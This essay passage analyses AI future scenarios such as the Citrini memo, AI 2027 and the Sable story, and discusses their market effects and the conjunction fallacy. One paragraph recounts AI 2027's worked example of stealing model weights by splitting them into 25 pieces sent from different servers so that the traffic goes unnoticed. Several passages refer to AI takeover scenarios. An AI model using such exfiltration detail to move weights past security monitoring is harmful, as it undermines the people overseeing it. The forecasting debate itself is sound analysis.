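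The memo names real companies. A blogger's list, *Companies, sectors, countries and regions affected in "THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS"* (2026), includes ServiceNow, which charges customers for each employee who uses its software and so loses revenue when they cut staff. In the memo's scenario, Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, defaults on $5 billion of debt and sets off a wider credit crisis. None of this requires a mind greater than a human one, so by Vinge's standard the memo isn't about a singularity. It is closer to *Counting Heads*, in which billions of people are unneeded.

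Commentators linked the memo to a fall in share prices. In *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*, eFinancialCareers says the memo's two authors "spooked the markets". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the memo as financial fiction that held Wall Street's attention for a week, and reports the trading firm's response that it ignored basic macroeconomics.

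If the link is real, it would be among the fastest effects any AI story has had, but timing alone can't establish it. Investors were also reacting to other news, including real AI products that might replace the same software. A fairer test would compare the companies the memo named with similar ones it left out. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that investors believed the story, because a trader who thinks it is nonsense may still sell because they expect others to panic.

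### What detail adds and what it costs

Kokotajlo's group argue that writing out a whole future makes them notice questions they would otherwise miss, much as the American military learns from rehearsing a war over Taiwan. For example, a novelist could simply write that spies stole OpenBrain's model, but the group had to work out how. In their account, which gives numbers a security engineer can check, a model of about three terabytes could leave in 25 pieces of roughly 100 gigabytes, each from a different server. At just under a gigabyte a second, each piece takes about two minutes, and the traffic doesn't stand out.

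Detail also gives critics specific claims to dispute. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, Kokotajlo responds to the programmer Vitalik Buterin's suggestion of giving individuals loyal AI systems that run on their own machines. He replies that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The two could therefore trace their disagreement to a particular technical problem, which would be much harder with Altman's "gentle" singularity. Kokotajlo's group now also applies the method to policy under the name "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare describes as testing a proposal by setting out in full how it might work in practice.

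Each detail added to a forecast makes the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening whatever happens to the others. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 90% a step, it is still only about 35%. A reader who considers the steps one at a time will find each of them likely and may not notice that the whole story probably won't come true.

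People often find a story more believable when it has more detail. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a political example in their 1983 article *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland, and gave a higher figure. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine, but a break together with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

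The 11% figure is right only if the steps are independent, and in a good scenario they aren't. For example, an AI that can do all the coding at an AI company makes faster research more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 50% chance. But *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, including a theft, a leak and a 6–4 vote, so the probability of the exact story must be tiny.

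Lifland accepts much of this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. He concedes that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks specific hypotheses are worth working out even when a particular one is unlikely. This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but readers may still mistake the example for the forecast, as the note of November 2025 suggests some had done. The quiz experiments on fiction suggest that a disclaimer may not be enough to prevent this.

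A story can be unlikely even when its ending is likely. If there were twenty different routes to the same disaster, each with a 3% chance and no two able to happen together, the disaster would have a 60% chance. But one vivid example can't show that the other nineteen routes exist. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on general arguments for this, so their conclusion depends on those arguments, regardless of whether readers find the Sable story plausible.

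*Faster, Please!* makes the opposite mistake in its criticism of *AI 2040*, proposing that readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if one key premise is absurd. That is reasonable when everything later in the scenario depends on the premise. But when a plausible step could replace the absurd one without changing the outcome, the rule would lead readers to dismiss too much.

Publishing several scenarios from similar premises would make readers less likely to treat any one of them as what will happen. Kokotajlo's group offered prizes for alternatives to its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and in January 2026 it published another scenario on its blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* In this version, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind it, because the real race had turned out closer than the one in *AI 2027*.
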